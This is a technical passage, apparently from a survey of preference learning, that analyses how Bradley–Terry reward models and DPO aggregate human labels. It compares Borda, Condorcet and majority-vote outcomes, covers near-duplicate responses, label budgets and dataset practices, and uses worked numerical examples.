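To prove this, let w be a response that has one label against every other response and won them all. The remaining pairs may have one label or none. With penalty λ > 0, the score equation for any response k can be written as

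λr_k = Σ_{j beaten by k} σ(r_j − r_k) − Σ_{j that beat k} σ(r_k − r_j).

Suppose that some k had a reward at least as high as w's. Since w beat everybody, and in particular beat k,

λr_w = σ(r_k − r_w) + Σ_{j≠w,k} σ(r_j − r_w), while

λr_k ≤ Σ_{j beaten by k} σ(r_j − r_k) − σ(r_k − r_w).

Every response that k beat also appears in the sum for w, and its term there is at least as large because r_w ≤ r_k. So λr_w is greater than λr_k, which contradicts the assumption. The fit therefore puts w first for every positive λ. Gradient flow from zero does the same, because r_w − r_k grows at a rate of at least 1 whenever the two rewards are equal.

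The proof needs w to have met everyone that k beat. An unbeaten response with fewer opponents can lose first place. Suppose that the labels are A over B, and B over each of C, D and E. They contain no cycle and agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. When all rewards are zero, each label pushes the winner up by 1/2 and the loser down by 1/2. One gradient step of size 1 therefore gives

- A: +1/2
- B: −1/2 + 3/2 = +1
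- C, D and E: −1/2 each.

B now ranks first because it has had more chances to win, even though the only label comparing A with B favors A. If training continues, A's reward rises until the model gives that label a high probability, while B's three wins stop raising B's reward once the model predicts them well. Under gradient flow, A overtakes B at about time 1.25, so a developer who stops training earlier gets the wrong order.

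A strong penalty has the same effect. Setting the rewards of A and B equal in the score equations gives λ = 5/(6 log 2) ≈ 1.20. B ranks first above this value, and A ranks first below it. For example, the rewards are 0.05 for A and 0.09 for B at λ = 10, and 2.25 for A and 1.01 for B at λ = 0.1.

More generally, if the labels contain no cycle, a fit with a small enough penalty puts every labelled pair in the right order. Some fixed rewards bring the total loss well below log 2, and the penalty on those rewards goes to zero with λ. The penalised fit minimises the sum of loss and penalty, so when λ is small enough its loss is also below log 2. A single pair in the wrong order would add at least log 2 to the loss, so the fit cannot contain one.

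No such guarantee holds when some pairs have no labels. Let the full ranking be A, B, C, D, and suppose the only labels are A over D, B over C and C over D. The fit puts B above A for every positive λ, because each has one win and B's came against a stronger opponent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* summarises the theorem of Xiao and colleagues but omits its requirement of complete data.

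### The pool of responses

Developers often choose a pool of responses, or a language model that writes them, and pair the responses at random. The pool then affects the rewards unless the Bradley–Terry model is true. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for responses drawn independently from a distribution μ. By the score equations, each response's predicted win rate against μ equals its actual win rate. Suppose the model gets the probability that i beats j wrong, and we halve the share of every response except j and raise j's share to make up the difference. If the rewards stayed the same, the error on j would count for more and the other errors for less, so i's predicted win rate would no longer match its actual one. The rewards must therefore change, but their order may stay the same, and it always does under strong stochastic transitivity.

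Near-duplicates change the pool in exactly this way. An extra copy of C adds p(A,C) to A's win total and p(B,C) to B's, which favours whichever of the two does better against C. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three types of annotator, in which A beats B with probability 0.64, B beats C with 0.64 and C beats A with 0.55. Their totals include 0.50 for a response against itself:

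| Responses in the pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

The copy moves first place from A to B, although it adds no information about what people want. These preferences form a cycle, so neither result is wrong by the majority standard. Copies can also change which option comes first when there is a Condorcet winner. In the five-labeller example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the fit puts red first although blue beats both other colours. Red and blue tie if the pool contains three copies of blue, and blue comes first if it contains four. Somebody who wanted blue to win could therefore submit it repeatedly.

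Exact copies are easy to merge before fitting, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose a weighted likelihood, in which each response is a point in a feature space, such as a language model's embedding space. The weight w(y) of a response y is the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. They multiply each pair's term in the loss by w(x)w(y), and each response's ridge penalty by w(y). Because the pair weights have product form, the rewards follow a weighted Borda score, with w in place of the sampling frequencies.

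A near-duplicate takes over part of the original response's region. In the paper's illustration, the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, and the response at (1,1) has weight 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9,1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the earlier 0.375, and the other two responses keep most of their weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in every reward can be made arbitrarily small by placing the duplicate close enough to the original, assuming that annotators value similar responses similarly and that the observed shares equal the true ones.

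Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o mini, which also simulated annotators with different interests in food, art and romance. They trained neural networks on one dataset with added near-duplicates and one without. Under the standard loss, the duplicates changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art. Under the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics barely changed. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because each description appeared in only one comparison. The researchers designed the experiment to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common such duplicates are.

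The weighting makes the order more stable without making it agree with the majority. If red, blue and green each occupy a third of the space, the weighted fit still puts red above blue. The developer must also choose the space and its boundaries, and that choice now affects how much each response counts, as the sampling frequencies did before. A strange response in an empty region can receive a large weight even if no language model would write anything like it.

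Duplicate entries can also help their owner when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this on public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. If two companies have equally good models, each has an even chance of finishing first. If one company submits its model twice, its chance rises to two in three, because all three entries are equally likely to win. The second entry also slightly changes the competition that every other model faces, which can help or hurt its owner. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance outweighs this effect when the model has a reasonable but uncertain prospect of winning. The advantage exists only because the number of votes is limited.

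## From the labels to the population

The single-label theorem of Xiao and colleagues concerns the winner in the collected labels. When each label comes from one person, the labels are a random draw from the population, and a second draw may have a different winner or none.

### Redrawing the colour example

If the five people in the colour example are the whole population, blue is the Condorcet winner. Two of them rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, so 60% prefer blue to each of the other colours.

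Suppose a developer picks a person at random for each of the three pairs, separately each time. The label on red and green always favours red. The other two labels each favour blue with probability 0.6, independently of one another:

| Blue against red | Blue against green | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wins | Blue wins | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Blue beats both others |
| Red wins | Either | 40% | Red beats both others |
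| Blue wins | Green wins | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | Cycle |

With a ridge penalty, the fit puts blue, the population's Condorcet winner, first in 36% of datasets and red first in 40%, and ties all three colours in the remaining 24%. Blue comes first less often than red even though the fit finds the winner in the labels whenever there is one, as the theorem guarantees. Breaking the ties at random raises the shares to 44% for blue and 48% for red.

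If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, blue comes first in 60% of datasets, red comes first in 40%, and cycles never occur. Anyone in this population who prefers blue to red also prefers blue to green, but drawing a new person for each pair removes this correlation between the labels. The effect grows with the number of responses. If there were eight other responses and the same 60% of people preferred blue to all of them, a single labeller would still put blue first 60% of the time. With a separate labeller for each pair, blue would win all eight comparisons in 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of datasets.

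### What more data does

A reward model learns from many prompts at once, and similar prompts share what it learns. Suppose a developer asks the colour question in N different wordings and collects one label per pair for each wording, always from a new random person. If the model gives a colour the same reward under every wording, the total loss is the same as for one prompt with N labels per pair. The fit then ranks the colours by their total wins over all N prompts:

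| Prompts pooled | Fit puts blue first | Fit puts red first | Tie for first | Blue wins both majorities in the pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 42% |
| 11 | 23% | 67% | 9% | 57% |
| 101 | 3% | 96% | 1% | 96% |

As N grows, the share of labels that each colour wins approaches the preference probability, so the fit approaches the population's Borda order, with red first. Counting the votes on each pair would show more and more reliably that blue is the majority's choice, but the Bradley–Terry fit uses only the win totals. In the terms used at the start, the majority relation is identifiable, but the fit is not a consistent estimator of it.

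Each prompt in this example has at most one label per pair, so every prompt satisfies the theorem's assumption. The theorem still does not apply to the trained model, because it assumes that the rewards for each prompt can be set independently, and a model that generalises links rewards across prompts. A model that memorised each prompt's labels would avoid the Borda limit, but it would reproduce the chance variation in those labels and learn nothing about new prompts.

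Averaging also happens within a prompt that has many responses. If a different labeller judges each pair of n responses, the share of comparisons that a response wins has a mean equal to its Borda score and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√(n − 1)), which is 0.18 for nine responses and 0.05 for a hundred. A large dataset with one label per pair therefore already ranks responses roughly by the population's Borda scores.

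The same limit applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that with enough data DPO's implied rewards follow the Borda order for the distribution that produced the responses. One of their examples has two equally common types of people and three responses:

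| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Each type chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry model. Response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.502 and response 3 with probability 0.520, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest average reward. But response 1 beats response 3 more often, with probability 0.575. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, DPO ranks response 2 first only when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the samples.

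Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for the answer options separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Changing how often each option appears could change the Borda order on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. Since sampling can't change the order when strong stochastic transitivity holds, the estimated preferences violate that condition on those 306 questions. The true share of sensitive questions may differ, because the estimates don't account for disagreement within each political group.

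Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial populations with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, although only one population followed the model. The learned rewards moved towards those best-fitting rewards in both populations as the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the Bradley–Terry population, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the other. Most of the remaining error in the second population arises because the model doesn't fit it, so more labels would not remove that error.

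### How often the labels contain a winner

If the population is evenly divided on every pair and a different person judges each one, the labels are fair coin flips. A given response wins all n − 1 of its comparisons with probability 1/2^(n−1). Two responses cannot both do so, so the probability that some response does is

n/2^(n−1).

If each pairwise label is an independent fair coin flip, the probability that n responses have a Condorcet winner, one preferred to every other response, is n/2^(n−1). This is 50% for four responses and 3.5% for nine. The probability that the labels form a strict ranking is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is 37.5% for four responses and about one in 190,000 for nine.

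Suppose instead that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the responses are spaced evenly, one unit of reward apart. The best response then beats the second with probability 0.73, the third with 0.88 and the fourth with 0.95. Its chance of winning every comparison is the product of these numbers, which levels off at about 60% as the developer adds weaker responses. Some other response wins all its comparisons in a further 18% of datasets, so 78% of datasets contain a winner, and in about a quarter of those the winner is not the best response.

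*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) studies cycles in the same evenly spaced model. The expected number of three-response cycles grows only in proportion to n, while the number of groups of three grows in proportion to n³, and almost all the cycles involve close neighbours. Three neighbours form a cycle in about 13% of datasets when they are spaced one unit apart, and in about one in 11,000 when they are spaced five units apart. Labels can therefore contain many cycles and still provide a good deal of information about which responses are good.

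*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion under different assumptions. At least three labellers each rank all n responses, and a majority of them decides each pair. In the simplest case, called impartial culture, the labellers are independent and every ranking is equally likely. The probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

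The paper extends this to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeller builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, cycles again become almost certain. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. With three labellers this is 1/√n, so a winner becomes half as likely when the number of responses quadruples. With any even number of labellers it is 1/n.

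These results describe small panels of labellers. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry model. So if all the weights differ, the population has a strict majority ranking, and a large enough panel would reveal it. The cycles come from asking too few people about too many responses. They also depend on the bounds on the weights, which force responses closer together as more are added. The evenly spaced responses above break those bounds, and the best of them keeps its 60% chance even with one label per pair.

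When there are few responses, cycles are much less common if each labeller ranks all of them than if a separate labeller judges each pair. With three responses and three labellers under impartial culture, whole rankings produce a majority cycle only when the labellers hold three different rankings that are rotations of one another, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Giving each pair to a separate labeller from the same population produces a cycle 25% of the time. In the paper, about 6% of random draws of the population shares of the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

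### Cycles in real preferences

There are few measurements of how often people's comparisons of model responses form cycles, partly because much of the public data could not contain one. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. SHP-2, a large dataset from Reddit and Stack Exchange, treats one comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score, so its labels always follow the order of the scores.

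*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. Among the groups of three answers that could be tested, GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7%, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The test left out groups in which one answer had already won both its comparisons, since the third comparison could not then complete a cycle. This raises the rates, and a judge that guessed at random would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining groups.

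An average rate of cycles can hide large differences between prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four language models compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. Cycles were sparse and concentrated in a few documents. Reordering the summaries to remove as many contradictions as possible therefore improved little on ranking them by win rate.

Elections provide better evidence about human preferences, though not about preferences between responses. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections. The collection includes sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes, and only 37% of the city rankings had a Condorcet winner. When there was one, the Borda rule selected it 88% of the time. If preferences between responses resembled these elections, a fit with unlimited, evenly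 spread labels would miss the Condorcet winner in about one in eight of the cases where one exists.

### Sorting from one noisy label per pair

Suppose the population has a strict majority ranking, and a separate random labeller judges each pair once. Each label then agrees with the ranking with probability above one half. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study how much of the ranking can be recovered from such labels. They assume that the labels are independent and that each agrees with the ranking with probability at least 1/2 + γ, for some fixed γ > 0.

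No method can reliably recover the whole order when n is large. Suppose every label is correct with probability 0.84, the rough figure used earlier for InstructGPT's labellers. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes the probabilities only for the label that compares them, so a method can do no better than trust that label when ranking the two. Nine responses contain four non-overlapping pairs of neighbours, so if all orders are equally likely at the outset, the chance of recovering the right one is at most 0.84⁴ ≈ 50%. For a hundred responses, the limit is 0.84⁵⁰, or about one in 6,000.

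Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, the order agreeing with the most labels is close to the true one. The distances of the n responses from their true positions add up to at most a constant times n, and no response is out of place by more than a constant times log n. Their later paper, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), gives similar results when each labeller provides a complete noisy ranking.

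*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor. It also gives a practical algorithm that achieves both bounds when every pair has the same error rate, below one quarter. The algorithm's running time is proportional to n log n, so it does not need to look at every pair. The original algorithm ran in polynomial time, but with an exponent far too large for practical use. *Just Sort It!* (2015) finds the same linear limit on total displacement for data from a Bradley–Terry model.

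The bounds concern the order that agrees with the most labels, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit to complete single-label data ranks responses by number of wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this counting method as a way to select the best k items. When every label is equally reliable, ranking by wins gives a noisier result than the order that agrees with the most labels. With a hundred responses and labels that are 84% accurate, neighbours in the true ranking differ by 0.68 wins on average, but chance shifts each response's count by about 3.7. A typical response in the middle of the ranking is therefore placed four or five positions from where it belongs.

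Counting can also be systematically wrong when some majorities are larger than others. Suppose each response in Xing's example is replaced by a large group of k responses. Members of group A beat members of B and C with probability 0.60, and members of B beat members of C with probability 0.88. Within each group, the response placed higher in a fixed ranking wins with probability 0.60. Every label has at least a 60% chance of agreeing with a single ranking that puts all of A above all of B, so Braverman and Mossel's theorem applies.

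The best member of A is the Condorcet winner and has about 1.80k expected wins. The best member of B has 1.88k, and the top 40% of group B all have more expected wins than the best member of A. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks the Condorcet winner roughly 0.4k places too low. The order that agrees with the most labels misplaces it by at most a constant multiple of log k, so even one label per pair can contain enough information to locate the Condorcet winner fairly closely.

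### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that affect how many labels the fit needs when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The margin of a pair is the gap between its true rewards. The fit orders a pair correctly as long as the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the margin, so close pairs need more accurate estimates.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the rewards of the responses used to test the model. It is defined using the difference h between any two reward functions that the model could represent. The connectivity λ is the lowest possible ratio of the average squared gap in h between paired responses to the variance of h over the test responses. If λ is near zero, two reward functions can make almost the same predictions about the compared pairs and still disagree widely on the test responses.

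For unrestricted rewards and nine equally common test responses, λ is 2.25 if labellers compare all 36 pairs equally often. If they compare the responses only in a chain, first with second, second with third and so on, λ drops to about 0.14, because small errors along the chain can add up to a large error between its ends.

If the true rewards are among those the model can represent, the average squared error in the reward gaps is, with high probability, at most a constant times C/λ. Here C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as labels accumulate. The share of test pairs in the right order is then at least

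(share of pairs with margin at least k) − D·C/(k²λ)

for every k > 0, where D is a constant. With the same number of labels, the error bound for the chain is about 17 times the bound for all pairs. Part of C falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels, so halving the guaranteed typical error in a gap can take 16 times as many labels. The constants also worsen quickly when the model allows large rewards, because σ is almost flat there and a label says little about the exact size of the gap.

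Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on four public datasets. They trained a small reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and evaluated all four on one set of general instructions, called UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

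SHP gave higher accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that poor connectivity lowered theirs. But another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model. Its labels follow a single score and can't contain a cycle, so the test could not detect a conflict with the majorities of human labellers.

The bounds have the same limitation because they assume that a Bradley–Terry model generated the labels, even in the version where the reward model can't represent the true rewards. They do not bound the distance to the majority order for a population like the one in the colour example.

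### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

With enough labels on every pair, a developer can learn the preference probabilities and therefore the majority preference on each pair. But Halpern and colleagues showed that these probabilities do not determine average satisfaction. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model serving different types of people should maximise their average reward. They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, whatever continuous relation links reward gaps to choices.

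A pair of populations shows why. Each person chooses between A and B according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, and the table gives A's reward minus B's:

| | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | A wins | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | +1 | −5 | 44% | −1.4 |
| Second population | −2.54 | +5 | 44% | +0.5 |

Both populations produce the same labels, with B ahead of A by 56 to 44, but B has the higher average reward in the first population and A has it in the second. The labels are therefore enough to determine the majority winner here, but not the average-reward winner.

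A developer also can't tell from anonymous labels how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a broad class of methods that minimise an average loss over the data, can consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap between types. With pairs of labels known to come from the same person, a developer can estimate this variance and use it to correct DPO approximately. For example, if each person in the table judged A and B twice, independently, A would win both times for 32% of people in the first population and 40% in the second.

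An exact method needs a label from every type of person on every pair. If each type follows a Bradley–Terry model and all types are equally common, a developer can recover the average reward by training only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because, among these pairs, the odds that everyone chose A over B are the product of each type's odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and converges to the right answer must discard the pairs on which people disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results makes use of those pairs but requires more training.

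### Does the theorem explain why RLHF works?

With one label per pair, reward modelling meets two conditions from voting theory that it otherwise fails, and Xiao and colleagues give this as one reason RLHF works well. This would explain success with users only if the winner in the labels reliably indicated what people in general prefer and the trained model reproduced that winner. In the colour example, when separate people judge the pairs, the winner in the labels is the majority's choice in only 36% of datasets, and pooling similar prompts moves the model towards red.

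The paper that calls the property "largely incidental" also warns that extra labels could remove it. Similar prompts can have the same effect, so a developer who has paid for only one label per pair may already have lost the property by training one model on a large dataset.

Recovering only the Borda order does no harm when it agrees with the majority order. In the low-noise example discussed earlier, A beats B with probability 0.70 and C with 0.60. With a single label per pair, A wins both its comparisons 42% of the time, while a fit to pooled labels almost always puts A first. In simulations in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), the Borda count performed almost as well as the best possible method when votes were noisy readings of one true order. The Borda order is also good for the many prompts where nearly everyone considers some responses better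 than others. Such agreement seems a more likely reason for the success of reward models than the number of labels per pair, though neither explanation has been tested directly. A test would need prompts where the Borda and majority orders differ, and enough labellers to establish both.

The usual measure of success, the win rate, also favours the Borda order. It is the share of comparisons in which people or AI judges prefer the new model's responses to those of a baseline model. This is a Borda score in which each opposing response is weighted by how often the baseline gives it. Suppose the baseline names red, blue and green equally often, and a tie counts as half a win. A model that always answers red then has a win rate of 63%, and one that always answers blue has 57%, although people prefer blue to red by 60 to 40. A reward model that favours red therefore leads to a higher win rate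 than one that favours blue, the Condorcet winner. A high win rate thus does not show that RLHF finds Condorcet winners.

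## Majority-vote labels and other remedies

A Bradley–Terry fit puts red ahead of blue in the colour example because red's unanimous win over green outweighs blue's two narrow wins. Xiao and colleagues propose removing that advantage before the fit by collecting several labels on each pair and training on the majority vote as if it were a single label. This can recover the population's Condorcet winner, but it requires many labels per pair when majorities are narrow, and it discards the size of each majority.

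### The majority-vote loss

The modified loss is

L(r) = −Σ_{i≠j} 1[p(i,j) > 1/2] log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the indicator 1[p(i,j) > 1/2] equals 1 if i won most of the labels on the pair and 0 otherwise. If no pair is tied, each pair contributes exactly one term, so a response's win total is the number of others it beats by majority. Lemma 3.5 in the paper states that the fitted rewards therefore rank the responses by Copeland score. It follows from the same subtraction of score equations that gives the Borda result. As with any single-label data, the rewards diverge when one response is undefeated, so the lemma needs a ridge penalty or a similar repair.

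Theorem 3.4 states that the modified fit satisfies four voting axioms when every labeller ranks all the responses. Two of them, Condorcet consistency and agreement with any strict majority ranking, follow from counting wins, as they did for one label per pair. Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, because a response that more than half of the labellers rank first beats every other response.

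The fourth axiom is Pareto optimality. Suppose every labeller prefers i to j. Any labeller who prefers j to a third response k must also prefer i to k, so i beats everything that j beats. Since i also beats j, it has at least one more win than j and ranks strictly above it. The printed proof omits the win over j and concludes only that j never ranks above i.

Xiao and colleagues let a developer break ties arbitrarily, which can violate Pareto optimality. Suppose one labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, D, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but the four pairs that mix {A, B} with {C, D} are tied. If the developer breaks these ties in favour of B over C and D, and in favour of C and D over A, then B has two wins and A has one. Giving each response in a tied pair half a label avoids this and keeps the weight of every pair equal.

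In the colour example, the majority labels give blue two wins, red one and green none, so the fit now returns the strict majority ranking, with blue first. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green.

### How many labels a vote needs

If the five people are the whole population, asking each of them about each pair settles the matter with 15 labels. Developers usually sample labellers from a much larger population, and then a vote can favour the wrong side. Suppose that a share 1/2 + δ of the population prefers w to a rival, and that k randomly chosen people judge the pair. The vote goes wrong only if the observed share falls short of its expected value by at least δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

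exp(−2kδ²).

With n − 1 rivals, the chance that any of w's votes goes wrong is at most n − 1 times as large. To find the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − α, it is therefore enough to have

k ≥ log((n − 1)/α)/(2δ²).

At a 60% share, with two rivals and α = 0.05, this gives log(40)/0.02 ≈ 184.4, or 185 labels per pair. The bound is cautious. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, use the exact binomial probability that a vote is right, which for odd k and a majority share p is

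ρ_k = Σ_{i>k/2} C(k,i) p^i (1 − p)^(k−i).

By this formula, 95 labels per pair are enough, with an error rate of 2.4% on each vote. The number depends heavily on the size of the majority:

| Share preferring the winner | Labels per pair, Hoeffding bound | Labels per pair, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 18,445 | about 9,600 |
| 55% | 738 | 383 |
| 60% | 185 | 95 |
| 70% | 47 | 23 |
| 80% | 21 | 9 |

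*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, puts the cost of one human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 95 labels on each of the three colour pairs would cost about $29 to $200, compared with $0.30 to $2.10 for one label per pair. For as many prompts as InstructGPT's reward model had, with only three responses per prompt, the total would be roughly $1 million to $6.6 million. Xiao and colleagues name the need for "significantly more labelers and data" as the main limitation of their proposal.

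A reward model that learns from many similar prompts does not need every vote to be right. In the earlier case of many wordings of the colour question, the fit now ranks the colours by their expected number of majority wins per prompt. If a vote favours blue with probability ρ, this number is 2ρ for blue and 2 − ρ for red, so blue comes first when ρ exceeds 2/3:

| Labels per pair on each prompt | Chance that a vote favours blue | Expected wins, blue | Expected wins, red |
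|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| 95 | 0.976 | 1.95 | 1.02 |

With a majority vote of three labels per pair, the reward model still ranks red first, however many prompts the developer adds. With five labels, it ranks blue first, but the difference is so small that detecting it with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 similar prompts. The number of labels needed per pair grows with the number of responses. For nine responses and 60% majorities, a majority vote needs 37 labels per pair to pass the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/n.

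### What a vote discards

In the fit to the majority labels, the gap between blue and red is 1.76, the same as the gap between red and green. Blue beats red by a 60% majority and red beats green unanimously, but each result becomes a single label. The model predicts that blue beats red 85% of the time. In the idealised model of reinforcement learning used earlier, with β = 5, a gap of 1.76 multiplies the odds of blue against red by about 6,600. A Bradley–Terry fit to only the original labels comparing blue and red gives a gap of 0.41, which multiplies those odds by 7.6.

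The loss of information matters most when the Bradley–Terry model is true. For example, A might beat B and B might beat C with probability 0.60 each in one population and 0.90 each in another. With enough labels, an ordinary fit recovers all the probabilities in both populations. But both populations have the same majority labels (A over B, B over C and A over C), so no method can use those labels to tell the populations apart.

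Majority votes from smaller panels preserve some information about the probabilities but distort it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a model trained on these votes estimates how often a panel will favour a response, rather than how often a person will. In their model, the fitted parameters grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the panel's size, so the predictions become increasingly overconfident as panels get larger. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, raises the related concern that training on combined labels rewards a language model equally for decisive answers where people agree and where they don't.

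One way to keep the information that a majority vote discards is to train on soft labels, which record the share of labellers on each side. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to soft labels still ranks by Borda score, because the loss for a soft label equals the average loss over the individual labels.

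### More votes or more pairs

A developer with a fixed budget can label a few pairs many times or many pairs once. Cheng and colleagues study this tradeoff in a model where each of n examples has m labels and every labeller's choices depend on the same linear weights. This is a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward if each example's features are the differences between two responses' features and the labellers' choice probabilities follow the logistic curve.

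When the model is correct and each of n pairs has m labels, the variance of the fitted direction, which determines the order of the responses, falls in proportion to 1/(nm) if the developer trains on all the labels, but only 1/(n√m) if the developer trains on majority votes. For a total of N = nm labels, the rates are 1/N and √m/N. Taking a majority vote of nine labels on each pair, instead of labelling nine times as many pairs once each, therefore roughly triples the variance, apart from constant factors.

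Majority votes have an advantage when the assumed curve is wrong or differs between labellers. Repeated labels then stop reducing the variance if the developer trains on each one separately, but votes still reduce it by a factor of √m. However, in experiments on two real datasets and one semi-synthetic one, models trained on votes were less well calibrated and made more classification errors than models trained on all the labels.

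All of this assumes that labellers disagree because the examples are hard to judge. In that case they share the same underlying weights, so one label per pair eventually leads to the right order. In the colour example, people disagree because they want different things, and more single labels only make the fit rank red first more reliably. Repeated labels are worth their extra variance there because they change what the fit converges to.

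Older work on image classifiers also treats disagreement as error. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated a budget of 15,000 labels. Collecting five votes per image produced 3,000 labelled images, 0.86% of them with the wrong label. Another method stopped collecting votes on an image once confidence in its label was high enough. It labelled about 50% more images within the same budget in one setting and 23% more in another. The same idea would save labels on lopsided preference pairs, though not on the narrow ones that decide between red and blue.

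Developers can also put more effort into a comparison without repeating it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which an annotator first picks the best of N responses. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more comparisons when AI judges make labels cheap. The paper states that finding the best response takes at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs N − 1 comparisons.

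The quality and choice of pairs matter as well as their number. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data improved the reward model very little, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method combining Borda and Copeland scores gave better rankings than random pairs when labels were virtually unlimited. For tight budgets, the paper recommends choosing pairs adaptively, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

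### How public datasets combine labellers

Public datasets with several labellers per pair usually have three to five. MultiPref has two experts and two crowdworkers label each of 10,461 pairs, and combines their choices by majority vote. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, keeping the majority label for evaluation but training on one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate ordinary data collection. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, takes a majority vote of three labellers.

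With an even number of labellers, the vote can tie. With four labellers and a population split 60 to 40, 35% of votes end two to two. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined pools of two annotators and found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided about half of the "majority" labels.

Other datasets average scores or drop disputed pairs. HelpSteer2 originally released only the mean scores of five annotators, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports, and later added the individual annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five preference scores per pair, averages the three that agree most and rounds the result. It excludes pairs where those three differ by more than two points. For the test set of *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on describing emotions in videos, three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs, and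 the organisers kept the 380 with consensus.

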